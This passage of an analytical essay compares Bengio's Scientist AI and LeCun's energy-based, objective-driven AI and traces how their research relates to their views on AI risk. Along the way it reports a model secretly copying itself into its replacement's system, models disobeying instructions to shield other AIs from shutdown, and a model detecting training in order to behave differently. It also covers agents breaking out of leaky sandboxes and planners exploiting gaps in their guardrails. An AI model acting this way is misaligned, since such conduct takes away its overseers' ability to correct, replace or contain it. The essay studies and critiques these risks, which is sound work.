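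That sum is easy for three molecules, but nobody can add up the rewards of all the molecules that might exist. A GFlowNet avoids the sum by building each molecule piece by piece. The possible choices are like branching pipes, and the network chooses each pipe in proportion to the flow it carries. If the first two molecules start from fragment A and the third from fragment B, the pipe to A must carry 6 + 3 = 9 units and the pipe to B must carry 1, so the network chooses A 90% of the time. From A, it chooses the first molecule with probability 6/9 and the second with probability 3/9. Their overall probabilities are therefore 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6 and 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.3, as the rule requires. Training adjusts the flows until the flow into each junction equals the flow out of it and the flow into each finished molecule equals its reward.

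The candidates can be theories as well as molecules. The reward for a theory H can be set to its probability before the evidence, P(H), times the probability of the observed data if H is true, P(D | H). By Bayes's rule, this product is proportional to the theory's posterior probability, P(H | D), which is its probability given the data. A GFlowNet with this reward would propose each theory in proportion to that probability.

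### From a missing part to a short wait

A researcher who spends years on an ability that machines lack has a reason to think human-level AI is far off. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought such AI was decades or even centuries away. He already cared about AI's social effects and had supported a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal in 2018, but he treated loss of control as a problem for the distant future.

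OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the spring Bengio expected human-level AI sooner than he had before. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and in May he and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio told the senators that human-level AI might now arrive within a few years or decades. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, says that after ChatGPT, Bengio could no longer hide behind the thought that serious risks were far in the future.

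In *Scaling in the Service of Reasoning & Model-Based ML*, a post from March 2023, Bengio and his student Edward Hu wrote that large language models still reasoned unreliably and could be confidently wrong. They proposed a world model that would hold knowledge in compact form, and a much larger inference network that would learn to answer questions by practising on examples the world model generated. The inference network could then grow without needing more real data. Bengio published this proposal for giving machines system 2 reasoning in the same month that he asked companies to slow down.

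A list of missing parts can imply a long wait or a short one, depending on its length. To use invented numbers, if researchers must solve the remaining problems one after another and have a one-in-ten chance each year of solving the current one, each problem will take ten years on average. Someone who counts five problems would then expect to wait fifty years, and someone who counts one would expect to wait ten. ChatGPT seemed to solve several problems at once, including fluent language and much common knowledge. It also attracted money, which improves the odds of solving the rest. If the yearly chance rose to one in four, the last problem would take four years on average.

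Bengio's reaction to later progress fits this reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In a Financial Times article that November, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio described the lack of internal deliberation as a long-standing weakness of AI. He wrote that he and many colleagues now thought the field might be on the brink of human-level reasoning. If system 2 reasoning was the last major capability AI lacked, o1 was much more alarming than another improvement in fluency would have been.

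However, this inference holds only if the list of missing abilities is complete, and researchers may notice the gap they work on more readily than others. Reasoning models also did not come out of Bengio's program. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, and did not use GFlowNets or rules about hidden causes. Bengio's research led him to watch for an ability that did turn out to matter, but engineers reached it by another route, and their results led him to revise his timeline.

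It had much less to do with why he thought such machines would be dangerous. *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, from May 2023, defines a rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, in a passage that the writer jai quotes. Bengio's argument starts from the premise that brains are machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that could learn as well as a person would then outperform people, because it has more memory and can communicate faster. If it also pursued goals that left out human well-being, the result could be disastrous. He considered both instrumental goals and people who might deliberately give a system destructive goals.

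System 2 reasoning affects when the first premise might come true. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the consciousness prior, and much of it matches what Hinton was saying that spring, so the two men's views on this point may not be fully independent evidence.

### A system that only explains

That May, Bengio also outlined a remedy in a post called *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* In the passages that *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* reproduces, he imagines a system that could suggest experiments while people decided how to act. It could not do chores such as washing dishes, but it might work out how a disease develops or which materials could capture carbon dioxide.

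Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* then added a decision rule to the idea. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even when others fit equally well, which can leave a network overconfident. A system that kept track of every plausible theory could check them all and refuse an action if any of them predicted it would cause major harm.

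Suppose a waterworks wants to add a new chemical to the supply, and the evidence supports three theories about it, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two imply that the chemical is safe, but the third implies that it reacts with old pipes and releases lead. A system that considers only the most probable theory would approve the chemical. In Bengio's notation, a cautious system searches for any theory H for which P(H, harm | a, c, D) exceeds a threshold, where a is the action, c the context and D the data. If poisoning is 80% likely under the third theory, that probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so with a threshold of 0.01 the system would reject the chemical.

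The network could still get the theories wrong. If it gives an implausible theory too much weight, it will be too cautious, which Bengio considers tolerable. Missing a plausible theory is much worse. A network that is missing the lead theory would split its probability between the other two, at 67% and 33%, and approve the chemical. Drawing more samples would not expose the mistake, because the network almost never proposes a theory to which it assigns a very low probability. Bengio proposes searching more widely and making sure the system has learned the theories people have already written down, so that it misses only what people miss too. That would help with lead pipes, but it would help less with a superintelligent system's most novel actions, about which nobody has written anything.

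Looking for one dangerous theory can also miss risk that is spread across many theories. If a hundred theories each have a probability of 0.1% and all predict poisoning, the total risk is 10%, but none of them crosses the 1% threshold. A safe system would also have to add up the harm across theories.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, derives an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. It does this by looking for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. The following year Bengio and a dozen colleagues presented the full design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The design has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. Bengio and Hu had proposed nearly the same division in March 2023 as a way to make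 AI reason better. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, lists a paper whose title credits the "System‐2 features" of Scientist AI with both better generalisation and better safety.

### The safety case

LawZero published its most detailed argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July 2026. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor can answer directly, which they compare to system 1, or use a second component, the Explainer, which they compare to system 2. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to judge, and these can inform its estimate, much as a mathematician trusts a conjecture more after seeing a sketch of the proof.

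The design depends on two changes to how companies train LLMs. One is to label most text as a record of what somebody claimed. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and the possible explanations must include that the Earth is flat. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could conclude that a group of people share a false belief. A user could then ask it about the Earth instead of about what people say.

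The other departure is never to reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. Earlier researchers had considered rewarding a system for making accurate predictions in the future. Bengio pointed out that such a system might lie to get more computing power, or get rid of people to make the world easier to predict. He would train the Predictor only to explain data that already exist.

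The main theorem limits the chance that this training will produce a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem is reassuring only if someone can show that the real ones are small.

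Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgments that fit together. If a harmful plan has to pass twenty checks and the Predictor has an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that the plan passes them all is 10⁻²⁰. But the errors might not be independent. A single false belief, such as that lead is harmless, could make the Predictor get all twenty checks wrong, and the chance of that could be close to 10%. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. The lack of such a signal makes a large C less likely but does not rule it out.

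The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries or groups of interacting Predictors. Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a finished algorithm for labelling the text. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, accurately describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

Experimental support is thin so far. LawZero reports one experiment in which Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, which engineers use in training, so a model that detects it might be able to infer that it is in training and behave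 accordingly. The finding supports Bengio's worry about present systems, but it does not test his alternative.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and check whether they became more honest without becoming less capable. It also planned to retrain existing models with the new method, which is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

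### Can it stay a predictor?

Some critics doubt that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals. One commenter on a LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could then emerge wherever its model didn't match reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls the plan "not doable" and suggests that enough intelligence could easily bring goals and the means to act on them.

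Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict the effects of its own answers without choosing the answers for their effects. Bengio compares such a system to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to do something stupid. His team concedes that the Predictor might hold beliefs it could not express, and that a hidden process inside it might slant its safety judgments while its explanations stayed coherent. They expect such a process either to show up in the explanations or to increase the training error. The reply is convincing about what training would reward, but whether goals could arise by accident depends on C and R, which nobody has measured.

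A prediction can help make itself true. If voters trusted the system enough, whichever candidate it named might win, so predicting either one would be accurate. Bengio would have separate code, which people can inspect, choose between the two predictions. That is better than leaving the choice to the network, although whoever wrote the code would have considerable power over the election.

One objection is that a few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. The code uses the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, takes the most promising one and repeats. When 80,000 Hours put this criticism to Bengio, he accepted it and said he should have explained earlier that an honest predictor could be the basis of a safe agent, which would consider both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the May 2023 post, he had proposed leaving actions to people.

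An agent of this kind could exploit errors in its own safety check. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand and an agent considers ten thousand harmful but effective plans, about ten will get through, and an agent searching for the most effective plan may well find one of them. Bengio proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail, training it so that the agent does not exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain, and rejecting actions in those places. In April he said that the mathematics for the Predictor would carry over to agents. The July paper nevertheless leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside its scope, so the guarantee does not yet cover the kind of system that companies most want to sell.

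### Can it arrive in time?

Using Scientist AI to monitor another company's agent would require a second large model. Wiblin suggested that this would double the computing cost, which Bengio called "roughly right". Bengio thought a specialised guardrail could be smaller, but one that is less intelligent than the agent is easier to fool. An agent built on Scientist AI would need about as much computing power as the best current models, far more than LawZero can afford. Bengio replies that a company could keep its networks, training data and most of its methods, so building Scientist AI should cost it about as much as building an ordinary model.

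Companies may still prefer the agents they already know how to build. Bengio argued that Scientist AI might be more capable, because it would have to break its reasoning into steps that the Predictor could check. When Wiblin asked why companies were not investing in it if that was true, Bengio said that they were under too much competitive pressure to try a new approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so if companies remain uninterested, the more likely reasons will be competitive pressure or doubts about his claim.

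Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio's plan allows for this by starting with a rough version that would not meet all the theorem's conditions but could still serve as an extra guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a similar supporting role. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would provide further protection. This more modest version looks achievable sooner, and it would be useful even if the theorem turned out to have little bearing on real networks.

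### Hope for the remedy, alarm about its use

In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that in January Bengio said he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, with no idea how to solve the problem, but was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk shared this confidence. Yet four days later, in *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*, Sharma (2026) quoted him from Davos comparing AI to a vehicle without a steering wheel or a brake. He wanted governments to plan for human-level systems within a decade.

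The April interview reconciles most of this. Bengio said he had become more optimistic mainly because about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety. He now thought a small group using AI to seize power was probably a greater danger than AI escaping control, because he could see a way to prevent an unintended escape. But somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and companies might never adopt the method. In November, four months after LawZero published its safety case, he was still telling CBS News that the world was racing towards huge dangers.

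He also said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable. This closely resembles the rule he wants Scientist AI to follow, under which one plausible theory that predicts disaster is enough to stop an action. But the resemblance is weak evidence that his research taught him to be cautious, because the precautionary principle is much older than GFlowNets and Bengio usually explains his standard by talking about his children.

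### Did the program produce the alarm?

Only Bengio's older work came early enough to have caused his alarm. He developed representation learning, the system 2 agenda and GFlowNets before 2023, none of them to support a warning about extinction. The first GFlowNets, for example, searched for molecules.

Bengio's research program informs some of his arguments about AI risk more than others. His explanation of why human-level AI might be close treats system 2, or deliberate reasoning, as the important missing ability. His proposal for making such AI safe draws on nearly all his earlier work, from hidden causes to sampling many theories. His reasons for expecting a superintelligent agent to be dangerous come mostly from outside that research.

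Bengio's research program affects how he interprets new evidence of danger. *Introducing LawZero* describes an experiment in which a model learned that its developers were about to replace it and secretly copied itself into the new version's system. In later tests, models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an instrumental goal does not easily explain this behaviour, since protecting other AIs does not obviously help a model with its own task. He thinks the models absorbed a human impulse when they learned to imitate human writing. That explanation would come naturally to someone who has spent a career asking what hidden causes lie behind text, although a researcher from another program could reach it too.

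The best evidence on whether Bengio's research program explains his views on risk is how those views changed. He became much more alarmed in 2023, but his central beliefs about intelligence did not change. He still thought System 2 was missing, and he still wanted to build it. The chatbots shortened his list of unsolved problems, and the program can explain why that mattered to him. It cannot explain why he had paid so little attention to the danger while the list was long, and his own explanation for that is psychological.

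The later change fits his research program much better. After months of work on the mathematics of Scientist AI, Bengio became more hopeful about controlling AI's goals and began to rank concentrated human power as a greater danger than accidental loss of control. His research might not be the whole cause, though. He told Wiblin that everybody, himself included, wants to feel good about their work, and that this creates a bias. He was talking about AI companies, but he had felt desperate and would also have wanted his own remedy to succeed.

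On this evidence, Bengio's alarm about AI risk changed his research program more than the program caused his alarm. He kept trying to build machines that reason about hidden causes, but he no longer wanted to give them goals unless he could first make them honest.

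## LeCun: energy-based models and world models

Yann LeCun thinks machines will be controllable if engineers explicitly build goals into them, and he considers today's chatbots hard to control because they lack such goals. Yoshua Bengio does not want to give machines goals until he can make them honest. Yet the two largely agree that today's AI lacks deliberate reasoning. Both use the term System 2, which LeCun applies to the planning that he thinks language models cannot do. Believing that AI lacks this reasoning therefore doesn't make a researcher either calm or alarmed, and LeCun's calm has more to do with how he would add it.

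### Answering by search

Most neural networks take in a question and compute an answer. An energy-based model takes in a question x and a possible answer y, and computes one number, E(x, y), which is low if the two fit together and high if they don't. LeCun and four colleagues laid out the approach in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (2006). To answer a question, the program searches for the y with the lowest energy:

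answer = the y that minimises E(x, y)

Suppose x is a video of a car approaching a fork and y is where the car goes next. A good model might assign an energy of 0.1 to the left road, 0.1 to the right road and 8 to the barrier between them. An ordinary network that must predict a single position, and is trained to minimise the squared distance from the car's actual position, does best by predicting a point midway between the two roads, where the barrier is.

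Dividing e^(−E(x, y)) by its sum over every possible y turns the energy of each y into a probability, which here is about 50% for each road and 0.02% for the barrier. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible next video frame. GFlowNets get around the same problem for molecules, but LeCun prefers to avoid probabilities, since a search only has to compare energies.

Training is harder because the model must not give low energy to everything. If it does, every answer fits every question and the model has learned nothing. One remedy is to make up wrong answers and raise their energy, but the number of wrong answers needed grows as the data become more complex. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) instead recommended limiting how much of the space of possible answers can have low energy.

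Researchers on both sides of the AI risk debate have used energy functions. Hinton's Boltzmann machine assigns an energy to every pattern, and Bengio's GFlowNets can use low energy as a reward. LeCun's distinctive step is to have machines also choose their actions this way, by searching for the plan that minimizes a cost function.

### Leaving out the leaves

To compare plans, a machine has to predict where each would lead. LeCun spent years trying to get networks to learn how the world works by predicting video, and he told an interviewer in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he was surprised when prediction succeeded first with text. In hindsight, he thinks text is the easy case because there are a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability. But in a video of a tree, the earlier frames don't determine exactly how thousands of leaves will move.

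His answer is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. An encoder turns each frame into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and a predictor predicts the representation of a later frame. Training compares the predicted representation with the actual one rather than comparing pixels, so the encoder can omit a tree's leaves and keep its trunk. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule.

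The encoder can cheat by giving every frame the same representation, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, prevent it with a two-part training score:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for badly spread representations

The penalty is small when the representations form a broad, bell-shaped cloud and large when they bunch together, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ at 0.1, a collapsed encoder with an error of 0 and a penalty of 10 would have a loss of 1. A useful one with an error of 0.3 and a penalty of 1 would have a loss of 0.4, so training would favour it. (These losses are invented, but 0.1 is the value that Maes and colleagues used.)

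The best-known test on real robots comes from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a model to predict the representations of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, so that it learned the effects of the arm's movements. They gave the program a picture of the goal, and it tried many sequences of movements inside the model. The energy was the distance between the predicted result and the goal picture, and the program chose the sequence with the lowest energy. After the arm made the first movement, the program took a new image and planned again.

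Assran and colleagues tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, trying each task ten times in each lab. The arm always reached the right position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a rival system that imitates recorded movements. They also tested a world model that generates video, which took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task. That result supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful.

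However, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks, and they had to find a workable camera position by trial and error. The model's predictions also became less accurate the further ahead it predicted.

LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million weights that one graphics chip can train in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large ready-made image encoder. It did better than that model at pushing a block into position, slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. To test whether it had learned any physics, Maes and colleagues made objects jump suddenly to another place, and the model's prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

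These are good results for short tasks in front of a camera, but they provide little evidence so far about whether JEPA leads to human-level AI. Both papers list planning over longer periods as unfinished work.

### The 2022 design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the whole machine that JEPA would be part of. LeCun published it that June, five months before ChatGPT's release. The machine has six modules, which are easiest to follow in an example, such as a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital.

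The perception module estimates the current state of the world, including where the robot is and who is in the corridor. The world model, which could be a JEPA, predicts what would happen if the robot turned left or waited. The cost module measures how bad each predicted state would be. It has a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic, according to lecture slides from Temple University. The critic learns to estimate future costs. The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

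Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect its output. The machine can then trace a high cost back through the world model to the action that caused it. It uses the same calculus as backpropagation, but to improve a plan rather than weights.

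Longer plans would need several levels. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to be in Paris. The top level plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, a lower level plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, and the levels below that plan individual movements. Each level leaves details to the one below. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor LeWorldModel plans at several levels yet.

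The result would be an agent with goals, a model of the world and the ability to search for effective ways to change it, which is close to the kind of machine Hinton and Bengio fear.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that AI needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). He gave Manyika three reasons. First, LLMs learn by predicting every detail of their input, which works for words but not for the physical world. Second, they produce an answer without searching for the best one. Third, no amount of extra training can cover every question, so a model that has seemed brilliant will suddenly fail on a basic question worded in an unfamiliar way.

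He also thinks text contains too little information. In the Harvard lecture he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. That comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the model gets. But this number, like Hinton's trillion bits, measures how much data flows and not how much anyone learns from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns almost nothing. Children who are born blind also grow up with normal intelligence, though they do have touch and hearing.

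LeCun's most quoted argument concerns errors. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per token, the chance of making no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 tokens and below 1% after 500. LeCun concluded in 2024 that LLMs were "doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

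The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model makes all its mistakes on a few hard questions, getting 20% of the tokens wrong in 5% of its answers and none wrong in the rest. The overall error rate is still 1%, but 95% of the answers are perfect, however long they are.

It also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once wrong, has a 20% chance at each token of getting back on track. In the long run, it will be on track 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, and that figure doesn't shrink as the answer grows. Models that reason at length before they answer often go back and correct a step, and an agent that runs a program can read the error message and try again.

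LeCun's own systems depend on the same remedy, checking predictions against the world. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel both feed their predictions back in to predict further ahead, and both papers report that errors accumulate. The systems therefore carry out only the start of a plan before observing the world again. If these checks can limit compounding errors in a JEPA, they should be able to help a language model too.

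The evidence on long tasks gives LeCun some support. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, timed human professionals on mostly software tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeded 50% of the time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of the task. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, so success falls with task length much as LeCun's formula implies.

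But engineers have repeatedly halved the failure rate of language models, and each halving doubles the length of task the models can manage. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has continued to grow. LeCun was right that small errors add up in long tasks, but he was wrong to conclude that LLMs could not improve. He could still say that companies have redesigned the best recent systems by training them to reason and connecting them to other programs.

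### A planner with guardrails

LeCun calls his alternative objective-driven AI. The planner would add up two kinds of cost and choose the plan with the lowest total:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the plan falls short of what the user asked for. The guardrail cost measures harm, and LeCun would make it unchangeable and apply it at every step of the plan. The planner would have to satisfy its guardrails every time it searched for an action, whereas an LLM's good behaviour comes from training that a clever prompt may override.

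Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver medicine and a patient is blocking the corridor. Plan A, pushing past, is quick and has a task cost of 1, but the guardrail adds 10 for hitting a person. Plan B, waiting, has a task cost of 3 because of the delay, and the guardrail adds nothing. The robot correctly chooses B, which has a total cost of 3 rather than 11.

A third option, plan C, is a shortcut through a side room that would pull out the cable of a heart monitor. The guardrail measures only collisions with people, so it does not detect this harm.

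| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: push past the patient | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B: wait | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C: shortcut through the side room | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot chooses C. It has no wish to hurt anybody and its guardrail is working exactly as written.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made a broader version of this objection in 2023. He argued that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable planner pursue what people want, and that LeCun's paper leaves this technical problem unsolved. If the cost fell whenever people smiled, for example, the planner might make them smile in ways they would hate. It would also have a reason to stop them from correcting the cost, since the correction would interfere with its plan. Other critics have warned that a simple rule such as "human pain is a cost" could lead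 to disaster in a sufficiently capable system.

JEPA could make the problem worse because its encoder learns to leave out details, and a guardrail can only measure harm that appears in the predicted representation. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the pictures kept the general layout of the scene but sometimes lost finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. An encoder that leaves out irrelevant details, such as leaves, might also leave out details that matter for safety, such as a cable.

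LeCun replies that engineers will work this out as they build. Fortune (2023) reports that he compared the问题 to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. Engineers later made them extremely reliable. He also expects progress to be gradual. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French article of October 2026, he thinks AI will reach the intelligence of a rat and then a dog before ours, which would leave time to test guardrails on weaker machines.

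This is a reasonable answer for most machines, and LeCun's design has the advantage that people could read the guardrails and add the missing one about cables. But a planner, unlike a jet engine, can exploit gaps in its guardrails, because it searches for the plan with the lowest total, and that total leaves out any harm nobody thought to include. Testing a rat-level planner would expose only the gaps that such a planner can find, and a more capable one would consider plans that its predecessors could not. LeCun's method works only if failures appear early and are small enough to learn from, and he has given no strong reason to expect that of a machine more capable than its engineers.

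### Horns, coffee and the Munk debate

LeCun has a separate argument that machines would not want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some social animals because it helped them survive and reproduce. Machines have not evolved this way, so they would lack it unless somebody built it in.

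Hinton accepts much of this, since he too thinks that digital minds escaped the evolution that made people warlike. He worries that machines might seek control as a means to other goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point to LeCun in an online exchange that autumn, with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that only extraordinarily foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding safeguards. He was therefore already relying on guardrails. His claim about evolution removes one reason machines might seek power, but he relies on the cost module to address the more important one.

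LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides at the Munk debate in Toronto in June 2023. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. LeCun said that future systems would have objectives and be steerable, unlike the chatbots people were worried about. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate goes to the side that gains votes, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

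LeCun accepts that machines will surpass people. He told Manyika that there was "no question" they would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that "we will still be their boss". He compared the relationship to that between a professor and a doctoral student, who may well be cleverer than the professor, but noted that the student is supposed to become independent. He is confident that AI won't become independent because he expects people to build it to serve them, which assumes that the guardrail problem has a solution.

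### Unsafe models and zero concerns

LeCun has a low opinion of LLM safety. His 2024 slides describe the models as "not controllable". BestHub's *LeCun Slams Hinton’s LLM Enthusiasm and Defends World‑Model Research*, a short summary of a podcast interview from May 2026, reports him saying that they can easily escape constraints. Yet he told Fortune that October that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

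He can hold both views because he thinks LLMs, which are hard to control, are too limited to be very dangerous, and that objective-driven systems will be easy to control even when they are capable enough to be dangerous. In October 2024, he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." and that AI was dumber than a cat, according to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us*. His position fails if LLMs become capable enough to do great harm before objective-driven systems replace them.

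The agent incidents of summer 2026, such as the Hugging Face hack, bear on that possibility. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and said he had "zero concerns" about these episodes, which he called "totally preventable". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

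LeCun may be right about the sandboxes. But an agent that does what it was asked to do, by a route its developers failed to rule out, is behaving like the hospital robot with plan C, so his explanation fits Byrnes's objection better than his own optimism. In 2024 he listed planning and tool use among LLMs' weaknesses, and a break-in requires both. If such models are no longer too weak to cause trouble, his optimism depends more on whether people can contain them. None of the incidents came close to causing extinction, and better containment would probably have stopped them, so they don't refute his view of extinction risk.

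LeCun is worried about people's fear of AI. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he is also more concerned about large companies shaping regulation to keep out competitors than about extinction.

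### Who changed his mind?

LeCun discussed his disagreement with Hinton in May 2026 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). According to the Chinese site 36kr, he said the three laureates split because Hinton and Bengio had changed their views and he had not.

He is right that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Hinton stopped believing that the brain was the better design, and Bengio came to expect human-level AI much sooner. LeCun's own main position has been steady. He argued in his 2022 paper that making language models larger would not be enough, and he still said so four years later, when it was a much less popular opinion.

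His more specific claims about language models have not lasted as well. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots could answer that question. In his 2024 slides, he said that LLMs were no good at mathematics or at using search engines and calculators, but they now routinely do both. LeCun told Manyika that systems which generate many possible answers and select the best perform a primitive kind of search, but he called them "no longer pure LLMs".

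That distinction is technically fair, because he had always said that search was missing. It also protects his prediction, because if every successful addition turns an LLM into something else, pure LLMs can remain a dead end whatever the companies using them achieve. But judging risk depends mainly on what those companies' systems can do, and LeCun has had to make concessions about that even though his conclusion has stayed the same.

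### Order, mechanism and change

The evidence on ORDER is mixed for LeCun. He worked on energy-based models and video prediction well before he argued publicly about extinction. But he and Zador dismissed the danger in 2019, three years before he published the design that is supposed to make AI safe. The full design therefore cannot have led him to dismiss the danger, although he was already talking about building safeguards into a machine's objectives when he answered Russell.

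On MECHANISM, two of LeCun's arguments could hardly have come from another research program. He rejects LLMs because they predict words without modelling the world or searching for plans, and he trusts future machines because guardrails can be included among the costs that a planner minimises. His other arguments are less specific to his program. A neuroscientist co-wrote the one about evolution, and anyone could make the ones about turbojets and leaky sandboxes. His program contributes most to his answers about how soon machines will surpass humans and by which methods. It also shapes his answer about safe goals, but his argument there is weaker.

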